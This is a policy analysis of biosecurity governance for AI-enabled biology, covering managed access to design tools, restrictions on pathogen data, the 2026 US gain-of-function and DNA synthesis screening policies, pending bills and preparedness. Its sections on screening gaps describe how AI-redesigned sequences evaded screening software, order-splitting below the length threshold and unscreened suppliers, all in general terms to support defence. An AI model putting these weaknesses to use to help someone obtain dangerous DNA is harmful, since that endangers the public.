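Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a detailed scheme for managed access to biological AI tools that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed in January 2026. It sorts tools into four levels of risk and sets out how to verify the user, the institution and the project at each level. The checks also depend on whether the user sends requests to a server or receives the whole model. A developer that runs the server can watch for unusual patterns of requests, ask for more proof of identity or notify the police, but it can't do any of this once somebody has downloaded the model.

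Scientists have resisted such controls. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, its 2024 model of protein structures, only through a website, so researchers could not run or adapt it themselves. After strong criticism, the company released the code and let noncommercial researchers apply for the model's parameters. EvolutionaryScale sold access to its full protein model, ESM3, and gave academics a smaller, less capable version to download. Both companies set these terms themselves and can change them.

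Small academic groups may not be able to afford a monitored service. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the federal government host such tools on a shared platform. This would remove much of the cost, but companies and foreign scientists might not want an American agency to keep records of their unpublished work.

Another option is to require an evaluation before release. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress to develop evaluation standards for AI in biology, and the Belfer group wants developers of the most advanced design tools to document the risks before releasing a model's weights (its learned parameters). *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes weighing risks and benefits earlier in the work.

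The National Academies committee was wary of restrictions based on hypothetical dangers. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains the committee's alternative, in which a defined development, such as a new dataset or ability, triggers further action. This would spare most research from needless rules. Because developers cannot withdraw a tool once they have released it openly, the approach would work best for such tools alongside a short assessment before release, which need not lead to a ban.

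The Belfer group would also make federal grants, contracts and cloud computing credits depend on basic safety requirements, which would cover universities but not privately funded or foreign developers. It also considers making developers liable for harm. One version follows the old rule on wild animals, which makes owners pay for any injury their animal causes, however carefully they kept it. Liability could encourage caution, but courts would act only after people had been hurt, and a university could not afford to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

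No federal rule currently requires managed access or an evaluation before release for biological AI tools.

### Limits on pathogen data

The National Academies committee found that biological tools are held back partly by a lack of data, so a government could slow the most worrying ones by controlling the data they need. A group of university researchers proposed this in *Science* in February 2026, and more than 100 scientists backed it. Their main concern is data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

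The proposal has five tiers, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay in the lowest tier, open to everyone. As the risk rises, users would have to register, then prove their identity and affiliation, then get approval for a particular project. In the highest tier, the government would review the results and strictly control any model trained on the data. Researchers could analyse the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment but could not download them.

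Scientists already accept similar controls on human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where a committee approves access to the more sensitive datasets. But those controls protect people's privacy from otherwise honest researchers who might identify them, while biosecurity controls have to stop someone who may lie about the whole project.

The proposal applies only to new data, because data that is already public can't be withdrawn. This limit makes the proposal less disruptive but also less effective, though its benefit would grow slowly as old data became less useful. Enforcement would be easier than it sounds, since a small number of laboratories hold most data on what pathogen genes do, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

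Choosing which data to restrict is harder. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, concedes that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk, Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports. She argues that governments should prepare anyway, because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do. Her group also worries that the controls could shut out scientists from poorer institutions and countries. Requiring membership of a recognised institution would exclude those scientists unless somebody helped them to qualify.

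No government appears to have adopted the five tiers. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments, partly to keep rival countries from generating sensitive biological data. Members of Congress introduced bills in June 2026 that would declare biological data a strategic national resource. Keeping data from rivals is compatible with the *Science* proposal, but it does not by itself stop an American laboratory from posting a dangerous dataset online. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend creating a central federal office to set common standards and requiring developers of frontier AI models to disclose what kinds of biological data they used.

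### The July 2026 research policy

The United States has gone furthest on laboratory research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries out part of Executive Order 14292. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. The policy is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July.

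It replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens altered in ways that could make them more likely to cause a pandemic, along with related policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump ordered it revised or replaced the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

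Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older policies relied mainly on a list of regulated pathogens. Scientists can easily look up an organism on a list, but a newly designed organism will not be on it, whether a person or an AI tool designed it. Officials therefore now ask whether the work itself could produce one of the seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. They also ask whether the result could seriously damage society, for example by filling hospitals or destroying farm exports.

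The phage experiment shows why both questions matter. The policy's definition of a biological agent covers microbes that harm any living organism, so it appears to include viruses that kill bacteria. The new phages also overcame bacterial resistance, which might count as infecting new hosts. But killing laboratory *E. coli* would not damage society, so the experiment would probably raise no concern under the second question.

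The decision on a grant involves several people:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposed work could fall under the policy and signs a statement.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits. A designated official certifies all the institution's applications for federal funding.
3. The funding agency checks the statements. If it is considering paying for potentially dangerous work, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
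4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

Agencies cannot fund work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or carries a substantial risk of, one of the seven outcomes. They can fund work with a lesser potential for such an outcome if the national body finds that it does not meet those criteria. Scientists who receive a grant must follow the plan, and their institution reviews it at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report the problem, they can lose the grant and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An institution may also be held responsible for a scientist's violation, and false statements could expose it to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New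 Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

This procedure depends on scientists assessing their own work honestly, though they have an interest in a negative answer. The national body may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year, which would be a serious check if it used that power fully. The text calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

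The national body was due by 18 October 2026, and funding agencies' guidance to research institutions was due by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. The suspension of potentially dangerous research, which Trump ordered in May 2025, remains in force until the new system is working.

### Work done with AI or only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents. The one exception is work that involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Once scientists propose to make or modify the agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply, whether or not they used AI in the design.

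| Federally funded project | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training a model or designing an agent entirely on a computer | Not prohibited |
| The same work carried out in a country of concern | Prohibited |
| Building a computer-designed agent with some potential for a listed outcome and serious harm | Allowed only after national review |
| Building one with a substantial risk of a listed outcome and potential for serious harm | Prohibited |

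Universities may have to review computational projects even when the policy does not prohibit them. They must evaluate all their life sciences research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, and the harms they must consider include dangerous information. Agencies could avoid much confusion by clarifying in their guidance whether such projects need review.

Scientists once needed animal experiments to learn which hosts a virus could infect and how mutations might affect it. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, AI models can increasingly predict the answers. Under the July policy, a federally funded group could therefore publish a dangerous design that its own laboratory would not be allowed to build. There is still a good argument for leaving computational work alone, because a file cannot infect anyone and a broad rule would burden thousands of harmless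 projects.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the materials needed to make one. It describes some biologists as too dismissive of the threat, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who are experts in both AI and synthetic virus design. On this view, a review of computational work could reasonably focus on tools that modify known human pathogens and leave most protein design alone.

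### Objections to the policy and gaps that remain

Scientists are divided over the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it, partly because no list could cover everything that biologists might do. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that others fear the restrictions will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. Under the policy, however, reviewers must weigh the value of research that leads to vaccines or treatments, and a review within 30 days is allowed in an emergency.

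SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry that the wording is too vague. Work has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful committees could apply that phrase differently. Some vagueness is unavoidable without the list, but agencies could reduce it by publishing examples of past decisions.

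Private research is a larger gap. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must also report their privately funded research of this kind every year, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. In 2025, Johns Hopkins asked Congress to extend federal oversight to the private sector and to computational work, but Congress has not done either.

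Sherwood-Randall and colleagues in the Belfer group found similar gaps in August 2026. Federal laboratory safety rules cover cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, only if they receive federal funding. Cloud laboratories also do not have to screen customers or experiments under any common standard. A new pathogen could fall outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only listed agents, although a separate law bans developing any biological agent for use as a weapon. The group recommends a single statute for high-risk research, and safety requirements for every laboratory that match the risk of its work.

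The group also writes that federal grants and contracts impose no biosecurity obligations on recipients. That is too broad now that the July policy attaches conditions to life sciences grants, but it still fairly describes grants to develop biological AI tools.

Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey make a related proposal in *Nature*. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they want policies on dual-use research to reflect the risks from AI and other recent technologies while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses. The July policy partly does this by requiring laboratories to treat an AI-designed agent like any other. It also requires the White House to review the rules in light of new technology, but only once every four years, and AI tools could change a great deal in that time. The White House group that monitors AI and biology could recommend an earlier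 revision, and would be better placed to do so if officials decided in advance which new abilities would bring computational work under review.

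## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The July 2026 research policy lets a federally funded group design a dangerous agent on a computer but not build it. Building such a design usually requires synthetic DNA, meaning DNA or RNA that a company or machine makes to order. Many laboratories buy it online, so a supplier sees the sequence and the buyer before shipping.

Controls on synthetic DNA orders are further along than those at any other point where governments could step in. Suppliers have had screening software since the mid-2000s, and many of the large companies use it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening requires very little of AI developers, because most of the work falls on DNA suppliers. This may help explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed the June 2026 open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening.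 AI sceptics backed it too, and GEN calls screening "a rare point of consensus".

A single supplier that does not screen orders can undo much of this work, because buyers turned away elsewhere can order from it instead. Screening rules therefore do the most good among companies that would not otherwise screen, which are also the least likely to adopt voluntary standards.

### How a supplier checks an order

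The supplier's software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any sequence of concern. The 2024 US framework defined these sequences by their "best match", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. A stretch of DNA was a sequence of concern if its closest known match came from an agent on the federal list of regulated pathogens and toxins. For international orders, suppliers used the export control list. The definition excluded any sequence identical to one in an unregulated organism or toxin. Related organisms share many genes, so without that exception suppliers would have flagged many harmless orders.

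According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the framework told suppliers to check every "window" of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 overlapping windows. Checking each one makes it harder to miss a dangerous stretch inside a longer harmless sequence. A shorter window catches smaller pieces, but these are more likely to resemble a listed agent by chance, so staff have more flags to investigate.

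The supplier then checks the customer. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* explains that the framework required this check for any order containing a sequence of concern and any sale of a benchtop synthesizer. Because the buyer is not always the person who will use the DNA, the US health department recommends in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* that customers, suppliers and resellers verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and keep a record of every transfer.

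A flagged order needs a closer look, but the buyer may have a legitimate purpose, since vaccine developers also need genes from dangerous viruses. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff at DNA companies like his investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the sequence.

Suppose a virologist at a university orders part of a gene from a regulated virus. The supplier can confirm that the virologist works there and that the laboratory studies that virus, then fill the order. If a customer with no affiliation wants the same gene sent to a home address, the supplier can hold or refuse the order and report it to the authorities. The supplier keeps a record in both cases so investigators can later find out who received what.

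Gammack writes that screening is costly to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a competitor that skips it may win the sale. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the cost of developing screening tools among the main barriers to wider adoption, and introduces the Common Mechanism, a shared program intended to lower those barriers. A small supplier that uses shared software does not have to write its own, but it still needs people who can investigate flagged orders.

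### Sequences that do not look dangerous

Comparing an order with known pathogens works less well if the dangerous part doesn't resemble any of them. Gammack expects this problem to grow, because AI helps scientists create sequences that are longer, more complex and less obviously related to anything in nature. Most will be useful, but a few could keep a dangerous function without resembling the pathogens the software checks against.

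In computer tests, a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade the screening software that suppliers use, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous if made. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The episode shows that suppliers can repair their software quickly when researchers warn them first, but it gives less assurance about future design tools, because software that passes a test today may fail a year later. The article argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them.

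The longer-term answer is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. The 2024 framework included a change of this kind, due on 13 October 2026. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Predicting the function of an unfamiliar sequence is scientifically difficult, so suppliers needed detailed guidance. The government had promised to provide it before the deadline but still had not done so with eleven days left.

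### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Concern about made-to-order DNA long predates today's AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same technology could be used in medicine or in an attack. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by the government and private organisations.

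In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the controversy may have pushed governments and companies toward screening. The following year, a federal advisory board recommended developing screening systems for both suppliers and users of synthetic DNA.

Industry acted slightly before the government. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, which also covers record-keeping and reports to the authorities. They updated it in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft of its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*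 in November 2009, which covered only suppliers of double-stranded DNA. The later version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), was also voluntary. It set baseline standards for the industry and recommended practices for everyone else involved.

The White House added pressure through research grants in April 2024. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) described screening as an "effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies. Because the framework was a condition of federal grants, companies that wanted to sell to funded scientists had a reason to comply. But a supplier could show compliance by posting a statement on its website, or by giving one to the customer and the funding agency. It could also choose its own screening software, so a company with poor software would have satisfied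 the framework if it honestly believed the software worked.

President Trump's order of May 2025 left the framework's status unclear. ChinaTalk writes that the administration "nixed" it, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted at the time that the order did not explicitly rescind the framework and still directed agencies to tie compliance to funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, announced that agencies would "revise or replace" it. Suppliers and universities therefore spent 18 months with a framework that officials had promised to change but had not clearly withdrawn. In October 2026, Ram was still treating the change to function-based screening as imminent. If that change took effect on 13 October, the White House replaced the whole framework 23 days later.

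### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

Most of the detail concerns what a supplier must do to become certified. The table compares the main terms with those of the 2024 framework.

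| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, backed by tests from NIST |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice, subject to any NIST standards available | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Sequences to check | Each 200-nucleotide window, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
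| Benchtop synthesizers | The manufacturer verifies the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
| Records | Suppliers keep relevant information | Suppliers keep records for at least eight years |

The most important change, shown in the first two rows, is the move from voluntary to verified screening. Under the old framework, the government largely relied on suppliers' own assurances. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting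 by the journal *Science*.

Benchtop synthesizers pose a newer problem, because a laboratory that owns one does not have to order each sequence, so no supplier sees what it makes. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. Under the new policy, a machine must have authorisation from a verified screener before each job. The policy allows limited offline use if the machine meets conditions that NIST has verified. This exception will probably matter to laboratories that keep equipment offline to protect confidential work, but it relies on the machine itself to enforce the rule.

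If screeners send flagged orders to the FBI or another federal authority, the new reporting system could reveal patterns that no single supplier can see, such as a buyer going to a second company after being turned away by the first. Suppliers must separately report any concern they cannot resolve. But many flagged orders will come from legitimate scientists, whose names may reach the authorities even when the supplier is satisfied with their explanation. NIST still has to standardise the procedures and deadlines, and its choices will determine how many such reports officials receive and whether they can pick out the serious ones.

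Buyers face much the same penalties as under the July research policy: immediate loss of funding, up to five years without access to federal money, and possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Agencies can again count one researcher's violation against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. A supplier with no federal grants has less at stake, but it would presumably lose its certification and, as a result, its federally funded customers.

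The government will introduce the requirements in phases over 340 days. Counting from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027. In that time, NIST must write the standards and then verify screeners against them. Suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener, and funded scientists cannot comply until suppliers have qualified. An early delay would force officials to choose between postponing the rule and restricting scientists to a few approved companies.

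### The same order from two buyers

In a hypothetical case set in January 2028, after the policy has taken full effect, a university and a company want the same 1,200-nucleotide sequence for work on a vaccine. Part of the sequence matches a gene from a regulated virus. The university has a federal life sciences grant, while the company has only private investors.

| Step | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
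| 1. Choosing a supplier | Must use an Adherent Supplier | May use any supplier |
| 2. Checking the sequence | A verified screener flags the viral gene | Happens only if the supplier chooses to screen |
| 3. Checking the customer | The supplier verifies the university and investigates the flag | Depends on the supplier |
| 4. Reporting | The screener reports the flag, and the supplier reports any unresolved concern | Depends on the supplier |
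| 5. Keeping records | At least eight years, so until January 2036 or later | Depends on the supplier |
| 6. Buying from an uncertified supplier | The university can lose funding | No penalty under the policy |

The university and the company are treated differently before anyone has looked at the sequence, so the difference doesn't depend on what the sequence is or how dangerous it is. If the company picks an Adherent Supplier that screens all its customers, its order goes through much the same checks as the university's. But a supplier that has no federally funded customers and does no screening may just ship the DNA.

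If the company joined the university's federal project and received part of the grant, it would be a subrecipient and would have to use an Adherent Supplier. Other laws apply to both buyers either way, including the ban on developing a biological agent for use as a weapon. But prosecutors usually enforce that ban after someone has done something suspicious, whereas screening is meant to stop that person from getting the DNA.

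### Gaps in the policy

The largest gap is in orders from private buyers. The text says officials should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds no mechanism for doing this. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes companies will respond by screening all their customers. This is plausible for a large supplier that serves universities, since running two procedures could cost more than screening everyone. It is much less likely for a supplier that has only private customers and would bear the cost without gaining any federally funded business. An attacker would have the most reason to look for this second kind of supplier.

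The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with competitors that skip safeguards. Certification reduces this disadvantage because funded scientists can no longer save money by buying from those competitors, but the disadvantage remains in the private market.

Esvelt also criticises the length threshold. Somebody could split an order among several suppliers, in pieces too short to require screening, and later combine them. A limit of 50 nucleotides is still much stricter than a 200-nucleotide window. Lowering it further would add many false alarms, because very short sequences occur by chance in many organisms and laboratories constantly order them for routine tests. Better information sharing among suppliers might do more than a lower limit, but a system that reports only flagged orders will miss orders that nobody screened.

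Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule on benchtop synthesizers covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in use, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. This gap should shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, although the policy sets no deadline for private owners to do so. Gronvall's broader objection is that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and screening cannot prevent this. She would also spend more on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for a pandemic, whether natural or deliberate.

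The criticism about NIST's budget may be the most urgent, because the other safeguards depend on NIST's work. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is certain to arrive in time for so much work. However, NIST already had a programme, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes its screening benchmarks as maturing. She also recommends expanding the American industry of outside screening firms, which could spare small suppliers from running their own systems, though NIST would still have to test those firms.

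Esvelt expects the policy to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety officers. Institutions are also forming the review committees that the July research policy requires, so the same people may have to set up two new systems within a year.

Finally, suppliers deciding whether to invest in better screening may reasonably wonder how long the new policy will last. It requires a review at least every four years, but the order to replace the 2024 framework came just over a year after that framework was published.

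### How to tell whether screening works

Certified suppliers will be easy to count once NIST's system is running. The count will not show how much of the market screens orders, because it leaves out companies that never applied for certification. It also will not show how often certified companies miss orders they should flag.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has proposed more useful measures. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set four conditions for 2030:

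- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers screen both orders and customers.
- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern.
- Attackers cannot easily find out which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

The first two targets leave more room for failure than they seem to. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those pass the tests, 72% of all suppliers screen well. The third condition matters because an attacker who could identify the other 28% would have many suppliers to choose from. Certification makes that condition harder to meet, since funded scientists need to know which suppliers qualify, and anybody can then guess that the rest may have weaker checks. A rule that covered every supplier would remove most of this conflict.

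The fourth condition guards against a system that succeeds by obstructing research. Officials could measure it by recording how many legitimate orders suppliers delay and for how long. They could measure the second condition by using harmless material, with official permission, to continue the kind of test *The Guardian* carried out in 2006.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. One is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, it would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. The Secretary of Commerce would write the screening requirements. According to Mondaq, the bill would also create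 a "sandbox" at NIST, where developers could test biosecurity tools, and order a review of all federal powers over biosecurity. The executive branch would then have to start fixing the gaps the review found, within existing law.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both the House and Senate bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan as narrower than the Senate's, but doesn't give its number.

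Congress had not passed S. 3741 or H.R. 10197 by 12 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that lawmakers pass a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The bill would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Department of Commerce would have one year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as familiar ones.

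Even if Congress met that timetable, screening rules would cover private buyers later than federally funded ones. A law signed in March 2027 would produce rules by March 2028, about five months after the White House policy takes full effect. Those rules would be harder for a later president to undo than the policy, though.

Such a law would directly address the gap for private buyers, but it would not automatically close the others. The Department of Commerce would have to decide whether shorter sequences should be screened and what to do about machines already in laboratories, and NIST would still need Congress to fund its tests.

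Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, and industry support makes a law more likely. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large suppliers could favour requirements that they already meet but a small competitor could not afford. Congress could reduce this risk by judging suppliers on test results, which would let a small firm qualify with inexpensive shared software that works.

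States may act before there is a national standard. California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits the state for acting but worries that different state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid by ordering from elsewhere. His company would benefit from a single national standard, but his argument is sound, because a supplier in another state can ship DNA to almost anyone.

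### Suppliers in other countries

An American law would have the same problem with suppliers abroad, since a buyer whom American suppliers refused would have many others to try. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, though this figure doesn't measure how much DNA they sell or how many of them already screen orders.

Hopkins thinks that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. A foreign company selling to American customers would have to meet American rules, and might then find it simpler to screen everyone. The November 2026 policy creates some of this pressure, since funded scientists must use certified suppliers. S. 3741 would create more by covering all American customers. Neither would much affect a foreign supplier that sells only in its own country or region, so those places need their own rules.

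Hopkins compares the American effort with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 for DNA suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require suppliers in the EU to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can become law. The British guidance resembles the American approach before 2024. The EU's proposal is closer to S. 3741 because it would put the duty on suppliers, which would protect against dangerous orders from both private and public buyers.

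Differences among these rules could burden companies that sell in several countries. Hopkins recommends aligning American requirements with international ISO standards, which could let suppliers prepare for one set of tests instead of several. Poorer countries may also need affordable help to meet any common standard. The Hindustan Times suggests that India could offer screening updates and compliance checks as an inexpensive service to laboratories at home and elsewhere in the Global South, much as it has built low-cost digital systems for identity and payments. Suppliers would have a commercial reason to use such a service if large markets refused DNA from companies that did not screen.

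## Funding defence and preparedness

Screening and the other controls will not stop every attempt, partly because a buyer can look abroad for a DNA supplier that does not screen orders. Governments therefore also pay for defences that limit the harm after somebody releases a pathogen or toxin. These include detecting outbreaks early, tracing their source, making vaccines and drugs, supplying protective equipment and keeping hospitals running.

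Most of these defences also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so a government can justify paying for them without settling how much AI helps attackers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at the Belfer Center cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A programme costing $10 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.07 percentage points. But the country that pays gets only part of the benefit, and nobody can see that benefit in a year without an outbreak. The Belfer group finds that US funding for disease monitoring surges during a crisis and shrinks afterwards.

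### What AI can speed up

AI helps most with the parts of defence that consist of analysing data or designing molecules.

| Defence | What AI can add | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Picking out unusual patterns in sewage, air and hospital data | Collecting and sequencing samples in enough places |
| Tracing the source | Matching engineered DNA to a laboratory's habits | Getting early samples and investigating suspects |
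| Vaccines and drugs | Proposing designs and finding existing drugs that might work | Trials in people, manufacturing and delivery |
| Protective equipment | Forecasting demand and tracking stocks | Making, storing and replacing the equipment |
| Hospital capacity | Predicting where patients will need beds | Training staff and building wards |

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a government that acts a week earlier faces about a fifth as many cases. Systems that track emergency department visits detect an outbreak only after many people have fallen ill, and in their data a new disease can look like a familiar one. In early 2020, the American systems could not distinguish the first COVID-19 cases from seasonal influenza. Studies of sewage found the virus four to seven days before clinical cases surged.

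Most American sewage monitoring still relies on tests for known pathogens, which can miss a new or altered one. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. It costs much more, and it produces so much data that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider AI the only practical way to analyse it. The software also needs repeated samples from the same places to learn what is normal there. The group would require a person to review each alarm before officials take serious action.

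### Tracing an attack

Attribution has usually been slow. The FBI took until 2008 to attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to the scientist Bruce Ivins. Investigators needed nearly 20 years to establish that an accident at a Soviet weapons plant caused the 1979 anthrax release in Sverdlovsk.

AI can help trace an engineered agent to the laboratory that made it. Laboratories choose and join pieces of DNA in their own ways, and software can learn to recognise these patterns. In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. It would probably do worse in a real attack, because such software can identify only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that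 researchers would need 10 to 100 times as much data to cover these laboratories, under strict access controls because the data could be misused.

Researchers do not yet know how well these methods would work on an agent designed entirely by AI, or whether AI could help an attacker hide the traces. Even a correct match identifies only a laboratory. Somebody may have stolen the material or copied the laboratory's methods to shift the blame, so investigators would still need witnesses, records and intelligence to identify the culprit.

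### Vaccines, equipment and hospitals

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed vaccine candidates in days and regulators authorised the first ones within months, but manufacturers took about another year to make enough for the whole American population. Faster design would therefore have saved very little time. AI could save more by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping scientists develop broad vaccines before an outbreak.

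According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, a team at the University of Cambridge has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The approach aims to protect against whole families of viruses, including mutated strains. Such a vaccine could be stockpiled before an outbreak, but it would first have to pass trials, which AI can do little to shorten. Moderna's trial of an experimental H5N1 bird flu vaccine, which began in April 2026, involves about 4,000 volunteers in Britain and the United States.

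Regulation can delay a response as much as manufacturing can. South Korea and the United States both detected their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. South Korea already had emergency rules that let private laboratories start testing, and by mid-February it was running about 20,000 tests a day. American laboratories knew how to make their own tests, but until late February they needed emergency authorisation to use them on patients. Meanwhile, the government's test was giving invalid results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the two countries had the same technology but different institutions.

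Masks and other protective equipment don't have to be designed for each new threat, because a good mask filters an airborne agent that nobody has identified yet. Governments can buy them in advance, although stocks expire and must be delivered. Hospital capacity is harder to build up in advance. AI might help a health service predict which city will run short of beds, but it cannot supply nurses. Britain needed people and equipment as well as data to respond to a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in April 2026. Officials followed events on a new data system called the Biothreats Radar, but also had to send a mobile laboratory to Saint Helena and drop medics and supplies by parachute onto Tristan da Cunha.

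### Britain's Biological Security Strategy

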